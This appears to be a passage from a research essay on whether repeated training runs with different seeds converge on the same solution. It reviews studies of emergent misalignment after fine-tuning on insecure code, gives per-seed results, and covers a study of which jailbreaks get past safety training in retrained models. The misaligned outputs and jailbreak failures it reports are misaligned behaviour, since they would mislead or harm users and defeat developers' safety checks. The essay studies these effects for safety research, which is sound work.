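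where P(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce *f*, and the sum covers every function *g* that fits the data. Nothing in the formula refers to a path.

Suppose only three functions fit the data, and random weights produce them with probabilities of 8, 1.5 and 0.5 in a billion. Networks drawn at random and kept only if they fit the data would compute the first function 80% of the time, the second 15% and the third 5%. The chance that ten such networks all compute the first function is only about 11%. Different seeds would therefore often give different functions, even though no network had developed step by step.

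Mingard and colleagues estimated both probabilities for a range of network designs and datasets, and found that they correlated "remarkably well". Both procedures strongly favoured simple functions with few errors. This is good evidence that much of what a network learns depends on which functions its weights can easily express. If so, different seeds may converge on a solution because it is simple for the architecture, and a researcher could sometimes predict this without following training.

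The match isn't exact. Mingard and colleagues report smaller differences that depend on training settings. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) made an earlier comparison on functions of zeros and ones, and also reports possible signs that training sometimes departs from random sampling. The comparison would be hard to repeat on a large language model, because the probability that random weights produce fluent text is far too small to measure by sampling. A small difference could matter a great deal for safety if it affected a rare kind of model.

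A better test of whether the path matters would change the order of the training material. Researchers could train 50 seeds with easy texts first and 50 with hard texts first, and continue all 100 runs until they fit the same data equally well. If 80% of the first group learned a rule and only 30% of the second did, the order would have changed the odds of learning it. If training instead sampled randomly from the functions that fit the data, the expected share would be the same in both groups. Carlsmith also treats effects of task order as evidence that the path matters.

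### What later seed studies add

Hebbar and Hubinger list eight properties that they associate with path dependence. These include variation between runs, separate clusters, the survival of early components, and the possibility of predicting the final model from a partly trained one. They suspect that the properties tend to occur together, but say they have no proof.

Later experiments suggest that runs with different seeds often don't end up with the same rule. In Qin and colleagues' models, which were trained to form questions, the final rule varied between seeds, a sign of high path dependence. But on the original version of the task, every model learned the linear rule first, so testing the models at that stage couldn't have shown which would later switch to the hierarchical rule. Only some did, which also weakens the argument from grokking.

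Xu and Tigges and colleagues found that the attention heads behind a skill can change after it forms, even if the model keeps the skill and the algorithm stays much the same.

Juneja and colleagues found two clusters of fine-tuned models, and most models stayed in their cluster as training continued, which fits high path dependence better than low. But a comment on Hebbar and Hubinger's post cites the consistent timing of induction heads as evidence against path dependence, and Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs later supported the finding that this timing is consistent.

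Another commenter argues that path dependence varies from one training process to another. This fits the evidence better than a single answer for all of machine learning. It also means that results from text prediction may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where a model's own actions affect what it trains on next. A small early difference between two runs could give them different training data, which would make the runs differ even more.

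### Emergent misalignment across seeds

None of the experiments described here measured how often repeated runs produce a deceptively aligned model. The closest evidence concerns other safety-relevant behaviour and comes mostly from repeated fine-tuning. Those fine-tuning runs all start from the same pretrained model, so they can't show what would happen if pretraining were repeated.

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, using two fine-tuning seeds for each. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code.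 A separate language model scored the fine-tuned models' completions of 240 sentences from 0 to 10, with 10 for fully aligned answers.

The effect was statistically significant in seven of 24 runs: both seeds in two models, one seed in three models, and neither seed in the other seven. (The paper's text gives six for this last group, but its table lists seven.) The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version scored, with an asterisk for significant differences. It also shows the last checkpoint before the effect appeared, in fine-tuning runs of about 40 steps.

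| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Last checkpoint without the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06* | 4.42* | Step 8 with both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | Step 24 with seed 100, step 12 with seed 200 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | Step 28 with seed 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671B) | 1.34 | 2.29* | Step 36 with seed 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* | Step 32 with seed 200 |

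Three models showed the effect only with seed 200, but it may also have been present with seed 100. With seed 100, the difference for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was 1.34 points, which didn't count as significant, although smaller differences for Qwen3-235B did. With seed 200, the effect didn't appear until step 28 or later in any of the three models, so the seed 100 runs might have ended too soon to show it.

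Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is consistent only in models above 200 billion parameters. Two seeds per model are very few for this claim, since two successes out of two are compatible with a true frequency as low as 22%. Seed 200 also gave the larger difference in all five models. If it put the examples in the same order for every model, that order could partly explain this, and the five results wouldn't be independent.

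The training data matter at least as much as the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. The test includes questions about safety and harm, which makes this result less surprising. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data with prompts outside the training topic, and reports that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. The effect can therefore recur when the topic changes. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data, which ten seeds on one dataset would not have revealed. A few good examples first appeared to repair a misaligned model almost at once, but this result changed after the researchers adjusted the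 data without changing its meaning.

The number of misaligned runs also depends on how researchers measure misalignment. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they selected afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the rate varies with the judge and the pass mark, and that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways.

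Averages can hide how many runs were affected. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. A mean misalignment rate of 20%, for example, could come from three runs at 20%, which would suggest that the recipe reliably causes some misalignment, or from two runs at 0% and one at 60%, which would suggest that it occasionally causes a lot.

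*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an experiment that bears more directly on path dependence, an attempt to reach a better-aligned solution to one narrow fine-tuning task by changing the learning schedule. None of the alternative schedules produced a model that was clearly better aligned and fit the training data equally well. This is some evidence of low path dependence for that task, though a different starting model or a larger change to the training might still have led to a different solution.

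### Refusals after repeated pretraining

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested models from repeated pretraining runs. They used 1-billion-parameter models from the DataDecide collection, which has three pretraining seeds for each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training with two different seeds, producing 150 models. They then measured how often each one failed to refuse about 3,200 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

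They then correlated these rates between models, prompt by prompt, after correcting for the noise from sampling a limited number of answers:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different safety-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining run nor the data | 0.779 |

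The order was the same for all 25 datasets. A new pretraining run therefore changed which prompts got past the safety training much more than a new safety-training seed did. Changing the pretraining data as well made only a little more difference. The gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with different safety data.

The result was different for how often models failed to refuse overall. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation and the pretraining run for about 32%, though the first figure is very uncertain (95% interval 12% to 70%). Still, a developer may learn more from a single copy about how often a recipe produces unsafe answers than about which prompts cause them.

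The agreement between models from the same pretraining run doesn't come from the seed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues trained one of the models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order but on their own hardware and software. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, barely more than models from different seeds did. Small differences in computation were evidently enough to change which prompts worked. A safety test of the original model would therefore reveal little about the particular weaknesses of a copy retrained from the same seed.
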